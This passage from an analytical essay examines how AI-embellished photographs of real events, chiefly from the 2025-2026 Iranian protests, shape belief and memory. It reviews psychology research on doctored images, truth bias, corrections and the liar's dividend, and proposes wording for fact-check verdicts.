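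Randomly assigning articles also leaves out competition for attention. On social media, a more dramatic picture might reach people who would have scrolled past the original, even if it persuades each of them no more. Evidence on written messages, however, suggests that true ones have the advantage. *Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) compared how persuasive true and false messages were and how readily people would share them. Its preprint, *Truth Wins*, covers four experiments with people and language models and a combined sample of 4,607. Messages that their writers meant to be true were more persuasive, and more likely to be shared, than those meant to be false. But an embellished photograph is partly true and partly false, so it is unclear which kind of message it resembles.

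Whether people believe a claim may depend partly on what they already know. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models argued for true and false claims in conversation. The models were equally persuasive either way when people had little prior confidence in the truth, but arguing for a falsehood worked less well on people who were already confident of the right answer. In one experiment that also included human persuaders, the humans were significantly more persuasive when arguing for the truth, but the models were not.

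This suggests why an embellishment might succeed where a fabrication would fail. Someone who follows the news from Iran may know that there were protests in Hamadan, but is unlikely to know what an officer did with a hose at a particular moment. The altered image agrees with what this viewer knows and adds a detail about which they have no firm belief. A fabricated massacre in a quiet city would conflict with what the same viewer knows. This explanation is an inference from conversations to pictures, but it assumes only that people know some things about an event and not others, without requiring half-truths to have any special power.

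### Altered photographs and memory

Psychologists began testing embellished photographs of real protests long before generative AI. In *Changing History*, Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007) altered pictures of two well-known events. They took the famous 1989 photograph of a man standing in front of a line of tanks near Tiananmen Square in Beijing and added a crowd on both sides of the tanks. They also put police officers and aggressive-looking demonstrators among the marchers in a picture of a peaceful 2003 march in Rome against the Iraq war.

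The study had 299 participants, according to UC Irvine's *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos* (2007). A revision guide for psychology students, *Sacchi et al. (2007) Changing history*, lists 187 Italian undergraduates and 112 people aged 50 to 84. Each person saw one version of each photograph, then answered questions from memory. The researchers asked about attitudes and about facts, such as how many people had taken part in the pictured events and whether anyone had been hurt.

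People who saw the crowded version of the Beijing picture gave higher estimates of the number of participants, but rated the event as no more violent. The altered Rome picture suggested violence, and its effects went further. According to the guide, 34% of the students who saw the original photograph thought there had been injuries, compared with 67% of those who saw the altered one. People who saw the altered version also recalled more confrontation and property damage, and those in the older group were less inclined to join a similar demonstration. In Live Science's *Fake Photos Alter Real Memories*, Loftus said the Rome picture had needed only "a few little upsetting and arousing elements".

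Fewer people recognised the altered Rome photograph than the original, and fewer found the event highly familiar after seeing it (52%, compared with 74% for the original). Some viewers may have sensed that something was unusual, but the answers of the whole group still moved towards what the picture showed.

Some of these answers may be inferences rather than memories. A student with only a vague idea of the Rome march could look at the riot police, work out that people had probably been hurt, and answer yes without recalling anything. The distinction would matter a great deal for an eyewitness in court, but it may hardly matter for a newspaper reader, who ends up with the same false belief either way.

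### A replication with obvious fakes

In *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*, Nash used the same method in Britain but added a group with good reason to distrust the picture. In the first of three experiments, 203 adults saw a photograph of the torch relay before the 2012 London Olympics. One group saw the original, with a cheerful runner and cheering crowds. Another saw a version in which a graphic artist had added protest placards and riot police and made the runner look worried. A third saw the altered version with a note that the image had been "Photoshopped".

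The other two experiments used a photograph of Prince William and Kate Middleton on their wedding day in 2011, with anti-monarchy protesters and extra police added. This time the third group saw a deliberately clumsy alteration, with objects of the wrong size and colour and a police motorcycle missing its front wheel. In all three experiments, Nash asked how many of every 1,000 people lining the streets had come to protest. The table gives the median answers.

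| Photograph | Original | Convincing alteration | Labelled or clumsy alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torch relay | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| Royal wedding, first experiment | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| Royal wedding, second experiment | 10 | 20 | 10 |

When Nash combined the experiments, the convincing alterations raised this estimate by 0.70 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who had seen the convincing fake would give a higher estimate than a random person who had seen the original about 69% of the time, counting ties as half. For the labelled and clumsy versions, the effect was 0.50, which corresponds to about 64% of the time. This effect appeared even in the last row of the table, where the medians match but the answers as a whole were still higher. The difference between convincing and unconvincing fakes was 0.20, with a margin of error that just reached zero.

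Participants were probably not just giving Nash the answers they thought he wanted. In the last experiment, he planted questions that made the study seem to be about policing. Only five of 217 people came close to guessing its real purpose, and he excluded them from the analysis.

The labelled torch photograph is also evidence about disclosure. In a pilot study, 27 of 32 volunteers could repeat the gist of the note, so most people in the main experiment had probably seen it. But the note did not mention the placards or the police, and Nash points out that some people may have assumed that only something harmless, such as the colour, had been altered. A general "AI-modified" label allows the same assumption because it doesn't specify what was changed.

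These experiments support only part of what Sacchi and colleagues found. The pictures raised estimates of the number of protesters and arrests, and there was weaker evidence that they made people think the protests more violent. But when Nash pooled the results, the pictures had no reliable effect on opinions of the wedding, or on whether people would attend or protest at such an event in future. Sacchi and colleagues had found significant effects in 16 of 27 tests on similar questions. It seems fairly safe to conclude that an added element changes beliefs about what it directly shows, but much less safe to conclude that it changes attitudes or behaviour.

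The effect of the clumsy wedding picture also fits poorly with the third premise. If an added element gained credibility from the scene around it, protesters who plainly did not belong there should have influenced people far less than protesters who fitted in. They may have had somewhat less influence, but most of the effect remained. Nash suggests that simply seeing protesters and police makes thoughts of unrest come to mind more easily, and that people mistake this ease for knowledge of the event. Journalists had also speculated about protests before both events, so the pictures may have reminded people of protests they had once imagined.

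An image can also create a false memory when no real event lies behind it. Nash describes a 2013 experiment in which Steven Frenda and colleagues showed people doctored photographs of political events that had never happened, including one of Barack Obama shaking hands with a former Iranian president. Nearly half said they remembered the events, especially those that suited their politics. The experiment did not compare these photographs with embellished versions of real events.

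People may also see an original image first and an AI-edited copy later. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested the effect of this in *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024). They showed 200 people a set of original images, then gave them an unrelated task. Next, they split them into four groups of 50, and each group saw one of four things: the same images again, AI-edited copies, AI-generated videos made from the originals, or AI-generated videos made from the edited copies. When asked about the originals, people who had seen the edited copies reported more false memories than people who had seen the originals twice. Videos made from the edited copies had the largest effect. People who watched them reported 2.05 times as many false memories as people who had seen the originals twice, and were 1.19 times as confident in them.

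This matches how some viewers must have come across the Hamadan scene, seeing the genuine video first and the altered still afterwards. Having seen the video may protect them less than one would expect. But the participants were remembering pictures they had just seen in an experiment, and their answers had no consequences. Someone who had followed the protests for days might have a firmer memory to compare with the still.

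### False statements inside true stories

One explanation for these results is truth bias, the tendency to treat information as true whether or not it is. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues argued in the 1990s that understanding a statement involves briefly accepting it, and that rejecting it is a separate step that takes effort. If so, distracted people should end up with more false beliefs.

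Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, tested this with reports of two crimes. In the first experiment, they told 74 students in Brussels that one speaker would give true information and the other false, then played them both reports with the two voices alternating. The true statements formed the core of each story. Seven false statements made the crime seem worse in one report, and seven made it seem less serious in the other. Half the students also had to count forms of the French verb *avoir* as they listened.

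The students then judged the offenders, for instance by proposing a prison term. They were harsher on the offender whose report contained the aggravating falsehoods, although they knew which speaker to ignore. The effect was medium-sized both for students who had been counting verbs (0.48 standard deviations) and for those who could give the reports their full attention (0.57). The effort of setting false statements aside therefore can't be the whole explanation, since even the undistracted students failed, on average, to do so.

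The truth bias persisted in a later experiment with equal numbers of true and false statements. It was weaker when the researchers presented the statements as a list instead of a connected story. This may be the most useful finding for the third premise, because it suggests that a false statement has more influence when it is part of a coherent account. An embellished photograph is similarly coherent, with the false fire lighting up a real street. But a story or a fully generated picture can be coherent without being true, so the finding does not show that the surroundings have to be real.

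Partial familiarity is another possible explanation. People tend to judge a statement true if they have seen it before, so a half-familiar statement might get half the benefit. McLennan's master's thesis, *How do people assess the truth of partially-familiar claims* (2023), tested this in three experiments. In the first, 292 people read 40 trivia claims and rated how interesting they were. After ten minutes of visual puzzles, they judged a second set of 40 claims true or false. Some were exact repeats, some were new, and some combined a familiar part with a new one. For example, someone who had read that the Nile flows northwards might now read that the Nile is the longest river in Asia.

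People judged the repeated claims true 25 percentage points more often than the new ones. They judged the partly familiar claims true no more often than the new ones, and slightly less often in some cases. A second experiment, with 208 people, left almost three days between the two stages so that participants would forget where they had read the original claims. Exact repetition then gave a 15-point advantage, but partial familiarity still gave none. In the third experiment, also with 208 people, McLennan showed the partly familiar claims alongside only repeated claims or only new ones, in case people needed a clear standard of comparison. Partial familiarity again gave no advantage.

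This is good evidence against the idea that any familiar element makes a falsehood easier to believe. However, McLennan tested familiarity, not truth, and the familiar part was often only the name of a river. He suggests that a claim feels true when its parts are already linked in memory, and few people link the Nile to Asia. The parts of the Hamadan still are linked much more closely, since most people associate protests with police and water cannon. A recognisable landmark might therefore do little to make an unrelated false scene believable, while a false detail that fits the kind of event in the picture could still be more believable because of its surroundings.

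### Applying findings about text to pictures

The table shows what the main experiments compared, since their results bear on different parts of the argument.

| Research | Material | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barchetti and colleagues | Text | True claim first or false claim first | Rating of the whole post |
| Hameleers and colleagues | Text | Accurate, partly false or completely false story | Credibility of the story and agreement with it |
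| Allen and colleagues | Text | Selected facts, exaggerations or fabrications | Feelings and opinions |
| Pantazi and colleagues | Speech and text | Aggravating or mitigating falsehoods in a true report | Judgement of an offender and memory |
| McLennan | Text | Repeated, partly familiar or new claims | Judgement of each claim |
| Sacchi and colleagues | Photographs | Original or altered picture | Beliefs about the event, attitudes and intentions |
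| Nash | Photographs | Original, convincing alteration or obvious alteration | Beliefs about the event, attitudes and intentions |

None of the photographic experiments in the table compares an embellished picture with a fully generated one. They show that adding protesters to a real photograph changes what people believe about a real event, but they don't show that the real photograph made the added protesters more believable. The evidence that partly false claims are more credible than completely false ones comes from text. A direct test would add the same fire to a real photograph of a street and to a generated one, then ask viewers only whether anything was burning.

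The effect of order is the hardest to extend from text to images. A reader sees the beginning of a sentence before the end, but a viewer can take in most of a photograph at a glance and may notice the false part first, especially if it is as conspicuous as a fire. A true caption, a news report from the previous day or a genuine video earlier in the same thread could still act as the opening claim, so the half-truth effect may apply to the post as a whole even if it doesn't apply within the image.

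The effect of plausibility probably transfers better, because a viewer has as much reason as a reader to compare a scene with what usually happens. Truth bias probably does too, since two very different methods gave similar results. The students tested by Pantazi and colleagues could not fully disregard statements they knew to be false, and Nash's participants could not fully disregard protesters in a picture that was obviously or explicitly fake.

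It is less certain whether Allen and colleagues' result applies to pictures. A photograph seems to offer evidence that a written claim lacks. Someone can doubt a sentence saying that police sprayed two protesters at close range, but the still image from Hamadan appears to show it happening. That might give an invented picture an advantage over selected facts, but the genuine video has the same advantage over a written report. Nash's experiments offer limited evidence here. The added protesters changed people's estimates of how many had been there but had no reliable effect on what they thought of the wedding. If that is typical, an embellished photograph can mislead people about what happened without changing their opinions any more than the original would.

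## Correcting the false part without denying the event

A correction of an embellished picture, like a label, should lower belief in the added element while keeping belief in the core event in line with the other evidence. A correction of the altered still from Hamadan fails if people who saw the image continue to believe that police aimed a jet of water at two protesters, or if they start to doubt that the protest happened.

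Suppose 100 people have seen the still, and 60 of them believe the jet was there and 90 believe the protest happened. If they then read only the word "fake", 20 still believe in the jet, but only 70 still believe in the protest. If they instead read a longer correction, 25 believe in the jet and 90 in the protest. Researchers who measured only belief in the jet would conclude that the one-word verdict worked better, because it persuaded five more people. They would not see that it also led 20 people to stop believing in a real protest. These numbers are invented, but correction experiments usually do measure only belief in the false claim. Researchers do not seem to have measured both results for the same altered picture.

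People can also be too confident that the core event happened. The Paris prosecutor's office knew of no attack like the one in the AI image of a robbed couple, so a correction that called the picture false but the robbery real would have introduced a new error.

### Why a false detail outlives its correction

People often keep relying on a false claim after a clear and credible correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Someone might read that the jet of water was fake and still mention it a month later when asked why they think the police in Hamadan were brutal.

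*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) describes one explanation involving two kinds of memory. Familiarity is quick and automatic. Recollecting the details, such as who said a claim was wrong and why, is less reliable and fades sooner. A question about Hamadan may therefore bring the picture to mind without the correction.

If familiarity is part of the problem, a correction could make things worse, because it usually has to repeat the false claim. Researchers call it a backfire effect when people believe a claim more after the correction than they did before, or more than people who never came across the claim. Continued influence is a milder problem, in which a correction reduces the claim's influence but does not eliminate it.

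Ecker and colleagues looked for backfire where it seemed most likely, in false claims that almost nobody had heard. In their first experiment, one group saw 12 obscure claims in the form of social media posts, half of them false. A second group saw only fact-checks, which repeated each claim with the word "TRUE" or "FALSE", and a third saw the claims and then the fact-checks. A week later, these groups answered questions that tested whether they reasoned as if the claims were true, then rated how much they believed the claims. A control group saw neither claims nor fact-checks before the test. Two further experiments varied the delay and how distracted people were while reading.

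Across the three experiments, with 1,718 participants in total, people who had encountered a false claim only in a correction overall held no stronger misconceptions than people who had never encountered it. The results varied somewhat between experiments.

Other attempts to find backfire have mostly failed too. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated a 2017 study in which corrections had apparently strengthened false beliefs about vaccines, but did not find the same effect. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* tested corrections of false explanations for news events and found that they generally did not backfire, even after a week.

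The exception came from scenarios the researchers chose because people would distrust the correction. The rating scales still showed no backfire, but people showed it when they answered in their own words. For instance, a reader who already distrusts local government may become more suspicious when a city spokesperson denies something, especially if the denial seems self-serving.

That exception could matter for embellished pictures, because the accused government may be the first to correct them. Earlier in 2026 the opposition channel Iran International shared an AI-generated video that supposedly showed political prisoners being taken to a Revolutionary Guard base to serve as human shields. Alimardani recounts that Iran's judiciary formally declared the video a fabrication. The judiciary was right, but some people who knew its record may have believed the video because of the denial. An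 independent fact-checker would do better to publish separate evidence than to quote the official denial.

The research also suggests that a correction should name the false detail. Ecker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which corrections that repeated a false claim reduced its influence more than corrections that avoided it, probably because readers notice the conflict between the two versions and update what they know. A vague warning that a picture "may have been edited" doesn't show them that conflict.

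### What the verdict should say

"Fake" is the shortest label and probably the best at stopping people from sharing a picture. It is accurate when the whole picture is fabricated, but on the Hamadan still it could lead someone who has not heard of the protest to conclude that the whole scene was invented.

"Altered" means that the file was changed, but does not identify the change. Readers also can't assume that an "altered" picture began as a real photograph, since Full Fact used the same word for the generated picture of people cleaning blood off a street. From "partly false", readers can infer that something in the picture is true, but they have to guess which part, and a supporter of the Iranian government could easily guess that the protest was the false part.

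A two-part verdict says what happened and what someone added. Fact-checkers often know both but put only one in the verdict. Full Fact's *Fake picture of human chain around Iranian power plant circulates online* says in its verdict that the image is not real and was made with AI. Only the body of the article mentions reports that Iranians had surrounded bridges and power plants after President Trump threatened to attack civilian infrastructure.

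News organisations face the same choice when they correct their own work. DW (2026) removed a photograph from a report on the January crackdown in Iran after an agency withdrew several pictures. In the new caption, DW gave the date of the removal and cited concerns about sourcing and "possible manipulation". It kept the report online. DW did not claim that the photograph was false, and readers had no reason to think that the reporting depended on it.

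For the Hamadan still, a short correction might read:

> People protested in the Iranian city of Hamadan in late December 2025, and police used water to disperse a crowd there. Someone has since altered this picture of the scene. The original video shows an officer speaking through a loudspeaker to the two people in front of the water cannon. It does not show police spraying them.

The first sentence does not depend on the altered still, because separate footage shows the protests and the original video shows the water. The last sentence gives readers a replacement for the jet. According to Ecker and colleagues, people are more likely to remember a correction later if it includes an explanation than if it only labels a claim false.

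The third sentence is deliberately narrow. It would be wrong to write that police used no water, and one video can't establish that police in Hamadan never sprayed anyone at close range. Where there is room for only a few words, "Real protest, false water jet" covers both parts.

The model correction resembles a "truth sandwich", which puts a falsehood between two true statements. Advocates hope readers will remember the truth because they read it first and last. König (2023), in *Debunking nutrition myths*, found that truth sandwiches reduced agreement with false claims about food. This shows that the format works, but not that it works better than a simpler one.

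*The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* (2025) made that comparison in two experiments with 1,046 people. Participants rated how far they believed false claims about cancer. Some then read truth sandwiches, others read corrections that gave the false claim and then the facts, and a control group read no correction. Both formats were highly effective, and the sandwich had no advantage, either immediately or after two weeks. The same was true of participants who favoured alternative medicine, who were especially likely to believe the claims.

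There is therefore little reason to insist on the order for its own sake. But a false claim about cancer is not attached to a real event that the correction might lead people to doubt. The opening sentence of the Hamadan correction is meant to protect belief in the protest, and the experiments did not measure anything like that. It is also useful because many people read only the first line.

### "It stands for something true"

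Some people accept a correction in full but reply that the picture stands for something true. Iranian security forces did attack peaceful protesters, so these people see no point in arguing about a hose. More evidence about the hose won't change their minds, because they already agree that its jet was added.

The psychologist Daniel Effron has studied why people excuse statements they know to be false. In *It Could Have Been True* (2018), he showed people political claims, made clear that they were false, and asked some participants to consider how each could have been true in other circumstances. For example, more people might have attended Donald Trump's first inauguration if the weather had been better. Participants who imagined such alternatives found the falsehood less unethical, mainly when it suited their own politics.

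Beth Anne Helgason and Effron found a similar effect with imagined futures in *It Might Become True* (2022), which reports six experiments with more than 3,600 people. Participants who imagined how a lie might later come true judged it less harshly because its gist seemed truer to them, though they still knew the statement itself was false.

The Hamadan still makes this kind of thinking easy. Police had a hose running and two people were standing in front of them, so a viewer needs little imagination to think the jet could have hit the two people. Accuracy requires a fact-checker to stress how close the picture is to the real scene, but doing so may also make the alteration easier to excuse.

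People who agree on all the facts can also disagree about what counts as "true." *The intentions of information sources can affect what information people think qualifies as true* (Isaac Handley-Miner and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies in which 1,181 people saw factual claims next to the correct information, so they knew how accurate each claim was. They still called a claim false more often if they thought its source meant to deceive rather than inform. They called it true more often if they thought the source was giving an approximate account rather than a precise one.

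The studies used statements, but something similar may happen with pictures. Someone who thinks Israel's Foreign Ministry wanted to deceive will call the Hamadan image a lie, while someone who thinks the ministry was illustrating the courage of Iranian protesters may call it true enough.

The best argument for such pictures is that genuine ones are scarce. During the January crackdown, guards at Iranian checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had protest footage. Contacts in Shiraz sent the human rights organisation WITNESS photographs of blood on a pavement, but Alimardani and Rigot explain that these showed only the ground because it was too dangerous to raise a phone higher. A generated picture of a whole street covered in blood may give a stranger a better idea of what happened than those photographs. If only literal records count, a government can hide its crimes by arresting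 everyone who films them. People also already accept courtroom sketches and dramatised scenes in documentaries, which are approximate by design.

This is a good argument for reconstructions, but it doesn't justify passing them off as photographs. A courtroom sketch looks like a drawing, so viewers don't expect every gesture to be exact. A photograph seems to record a particular moment, and viewers can't tell which parts the editor considered approximate. A drawing of the street in Tehran, with the witness's account beside it, could convey the same gist without misleading anyone. The deception also achieves less than its defenders may think, if Allen and colleagues are right that well-chosen facts change opinions as much as lies do.

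A more serious objection is that the false detail harms the people whose complaint is real. On 21 April 2026, President Trump posted retouched portraits of eight Iranian women with another user's claim that Iran was about to hang them. By the end of the day, Iran's judiciary had called the post "fake news" and said that some of the women were free and the others would at most go to prison.

This reply left out the cases against two of the eight. Alimardani writes that a Tehran court had sentenced Bita Hemmati to death earlier that month, after a prosecution that relied on forced confessions. Mahboubeh Shabani had used her motorcycle to transport wounded protesters and faced a possible death sentence for it. Because the claim about all eight was false, the judiciary could deny it without mentioning either case. Iran's embassy in South Africa then posted eight AI-generated women and joked that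 they would be executed the next day.

The harm in this example came mainly from the words. The judiciary was responding to the claim about executions, and it could have done so even if the portraits had not been retouched. The retouching caused a separate problem by making photographs of real prisoners look artificial, which led people to argue about whether AI had generated them.

It is also hard to know how much difference any one false picture makes. The Iranian state was dismissing evidence of its violence as foreign fabrication long before generative AI. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the debunked picture of the bloody street gave the government what it needed to cast doubt on all records of the January killings, but their article gives no example of an official citing that picture. The harm is plausible and serious, and it falls on people who had no say in whether anyone made the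 picture.

### The liar's dividend

In 2018 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. This advantage depends on the public knowing that convincing fakes exist.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. The politicians were two Democrats and two Republicans, none still in office. In four of the experiments, some participants saw no response from the politician, while others saw a statement, written by the researchers, that dismissed the report as fake. One version emphasised how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed the politician's opponents and appealed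 to supporters.

In two of these experiments, in February 2021 and November 2022, some participants got a video of the remark and others got a written report. The table shows how much each statement raised support for the politician compared with saying nothing, in standard deviations.

| Statement | Written report, 2021 | Written report, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
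| My opponents are behind this | 0.15 | 0.21 | No reliable effect | 0.14 |

Dismissing written reports of a scandal had effects large enough to matter in politics. In the 2021 experiment, about 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a dismissal. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less hostile.

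The tactic failed against video in three of four tests. The exception came just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. By then, the share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen from 22% to 8%. Schiff and colleagues could not tell which of these mattered, or whether the two samples differed in some other way. They also point out that the statements were not quite equivalent. The politician denied the written story but called the video a deepfake, a claim that requires someone to have made one.

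Compared with silence, the dismissals did not reduce trust in the media, and they reduced belief in the scandal in only one experiment, which asked directly whether the politician had "really said" the words. In that experiment, 44% of people who saw no response believed it, compared with 35% or 36% of those who read a dismissal. In the other experiments that compared dismissal with silence, dismissals raised support for the politician without reliably changing belief, so some people may have backed the politician for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

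The advantage may not depend on deepfakes. In one experiment, a claim of misinformation did better than an apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but it did better than a plain denial by only 0.06, a difference that could be due to chance. Politicians used plain denials long before deepfakes existed. According to a summary of the research, Schiff and colleagues found in another experiment that fact-checking could eliminate the gain.

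The video results are encouraging for people who film abuses, but they are at least four years old, and most people now know that AI can produce a realistic video. The experiments also left out the distinctive feature of embellishment, because the politicians in them had no fake to point to. A government that wants to dismiss a real video of a protest can point to the gibberish on police vests in an altered still from the same scene. The fourth premise depends on this making the dismissal more convincing, which the experiments didn't test.

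People have used an altered copy this way in at least one clear case. According to Alimardani and Rigot, in April 2024 someone used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a photograph from Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Others then shared the picture as supposed proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. The investigator Tal Hagin found the original photograph, but the altered one kept circulating.

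The added leg was useful because people noticed it, whereas an added element normally has to go unnoticed. The case also shows the danger of a one-word verdict. A fact-checker who called the picture "fake" would have been right about the leg but would have repeated what the people spreading the picture wanted others to believe about the man.

### Doubt about genuine footage from Iran

By 2026 people on every side of the conflict in Iran were accusing others of faking evidence. The Atlantic's *How Doubt Became a Weapon in Iran* describes the protests and the violent crackdown as real, but the accounts and pictures of them as "riddled with accusations of AI manipulation and fakery". In a video report carried by Guardian Nigeria, the journalist Vedika Bahl examined claims that the crowds were smaller than they looked, or that camera tricks or AI had enlarged them.

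One of the best-known videos from the start of the protests shows a person in black sitting in a Tehran street in front of security forces on motorbikes. The New Arab's *Video of protester defying police in Iran goes viral* (2025) reported that viewers compared the scene with the man who faced the tanks near Tiananmen Square. The best evidence that the video is genuine came five months later, when Masud Piyahu said in RFE/RL's *Iranian Man 'Going To Prison' For Filming Tehran's Tiananmen Moment* that he had filmed it and was about to begin a ten-year prison sentence. His lawyers said he had posted it on a private account and others had spread it.

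Piyahu's account would also help if a copy of the video were altered. If someone sharpened a frame with AI and a critic found a mangled hand in it, the flaw would be real, but it wouldn't show whether a person had sat down in front of the motorbikes, and the critic would still have to explain why a man was going to prison for filming the event.

Opponents of the Iranian government also dismissed genuine evidence. On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated, and later checks found it authentic. Alimardani and Rigot relate this to the state's long record of lying, which had left many Iranians unwilling to believe officials even about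 real deaths. The critics did not need an altered copy of the photograph to dismiss it, though embellishment could still make this kind of denial easier.

Distrust of a source can be reasonable even when the accusation of fakery is wrong. In May 2025 a video showed Palestinians cheering in a queue at an aid site run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which had American and Israeli backing. Social media users called the video AI-generated, but Hany Farid found no sign that it was. Alimardani and Rigot think the footage is real but its message, that Palestinians welcomed the foundation, is deceptive. A two-part correction would also be useful here, and could confirm that the video is genuine while adding that people in a food queue may cheer for reasons other than approval of whoever runs the site.

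Ordinary retouching can also make it easier for critics to dismiss real photographs as fake. After the strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March, users circulated the bogus heatmaps to claim that Erfan Kouchari's photographs were fake. Tech Policy Press found that Kouchari had heavily processed the published pictures. He posted the originals beside the edited versions, and both showed the same young man, elderly man and girl in pyjamas in the same positions. In the caption, he predicted that even the raw photographs would not convince his critics. The post received 615 likes before he deleted it.

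Better evidence already existed in pictures that a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had taken of the same scene seconds later from another position. But both men worked through the same agency, and Kouchari's pictures were for a state-affiliated outlet, so people who distrusted the state could reject both sets. The originals showed that Kouchari's editing had not changed the scene, but people could still doubt his honesty.

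Some attacks on genuine pictures misused real forensic methods. On 9 March The New York Times published a photograph of crowds in Tehran after the announcement that Mojtaba Khamenei would be Supreme Leader. An account calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute claimed, in a thread that drew more than 600,000 views, that the picture was fabricated. Its evidence included error level analysis, a method for finding differences in compression across a picture. But the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the buttons and text around the photograph. The newspaper replied that the analysis misrepresented normal compression. By then, many Iranians abroad had accepted that the picture was AI-generated.

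The dispute over videos of pro-government rallies is harder to settle. On 12 January the state broadcaster, IRIB, released what it described as helicopter footage of a march in Tehran. Iran International's *Iran state media rally video draws online doubts* (2026) reports that viewers suspected a green screen, partly because the wind moved the reporter's hair but not his clothes. The reporter insisted in a second video that the footage was authentic, but some viewers found inconsistencies in that video too. IRIB had previously passed off old footage of Russian missiles as Iranian strikes, which is a good reason for suspicion but not proof. Iran International is not neutral either, given its own AI-generated video of prisoners. Even if the reporter had stood in front of a green screen, the crowd behind him could have been real.

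A similar dispute followed a rally on 11 February in Ilam, a province in western Iran where security forces had killed protesters in January. Fars, a news agency linked to the Revolutionary Guards, posted a video of the crowd, and users on X asked Grok about it. The New Region's *IRGC-affiliated media denies alleged doctoring of pro-Iranian gov’t protest video* (2026) reports that, according to Grok, the video showed signs of editing and repeated sections, as if someone had mirrored part of the crowd, but did not appear to be entirely AI-generated. Fars replied that "hostile movements" had called the pictures a product of artificial intelligence.

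Grok had described a possible embellishment, but Fars responded as if Grok had alleged complete fabrication. Both could have been right if the march was real and an editor had made the crowd look bigger.

Grok's answer is poor evidence on its own. Tech Policy Press recorded chatbots, including Grok, giving false answers about disputed footage during the June 2025 war. But a mirrored crowd is one of the easier alterations to check. Anyone with the video could look for the same marcher in two places, much as bloggers found repeated smoke in Adnan Hajj's photograph of Beirut. The New Region reports no such check. Finding the same marcher twice would show that the video exaggerated the crowd, but not how many people marched.
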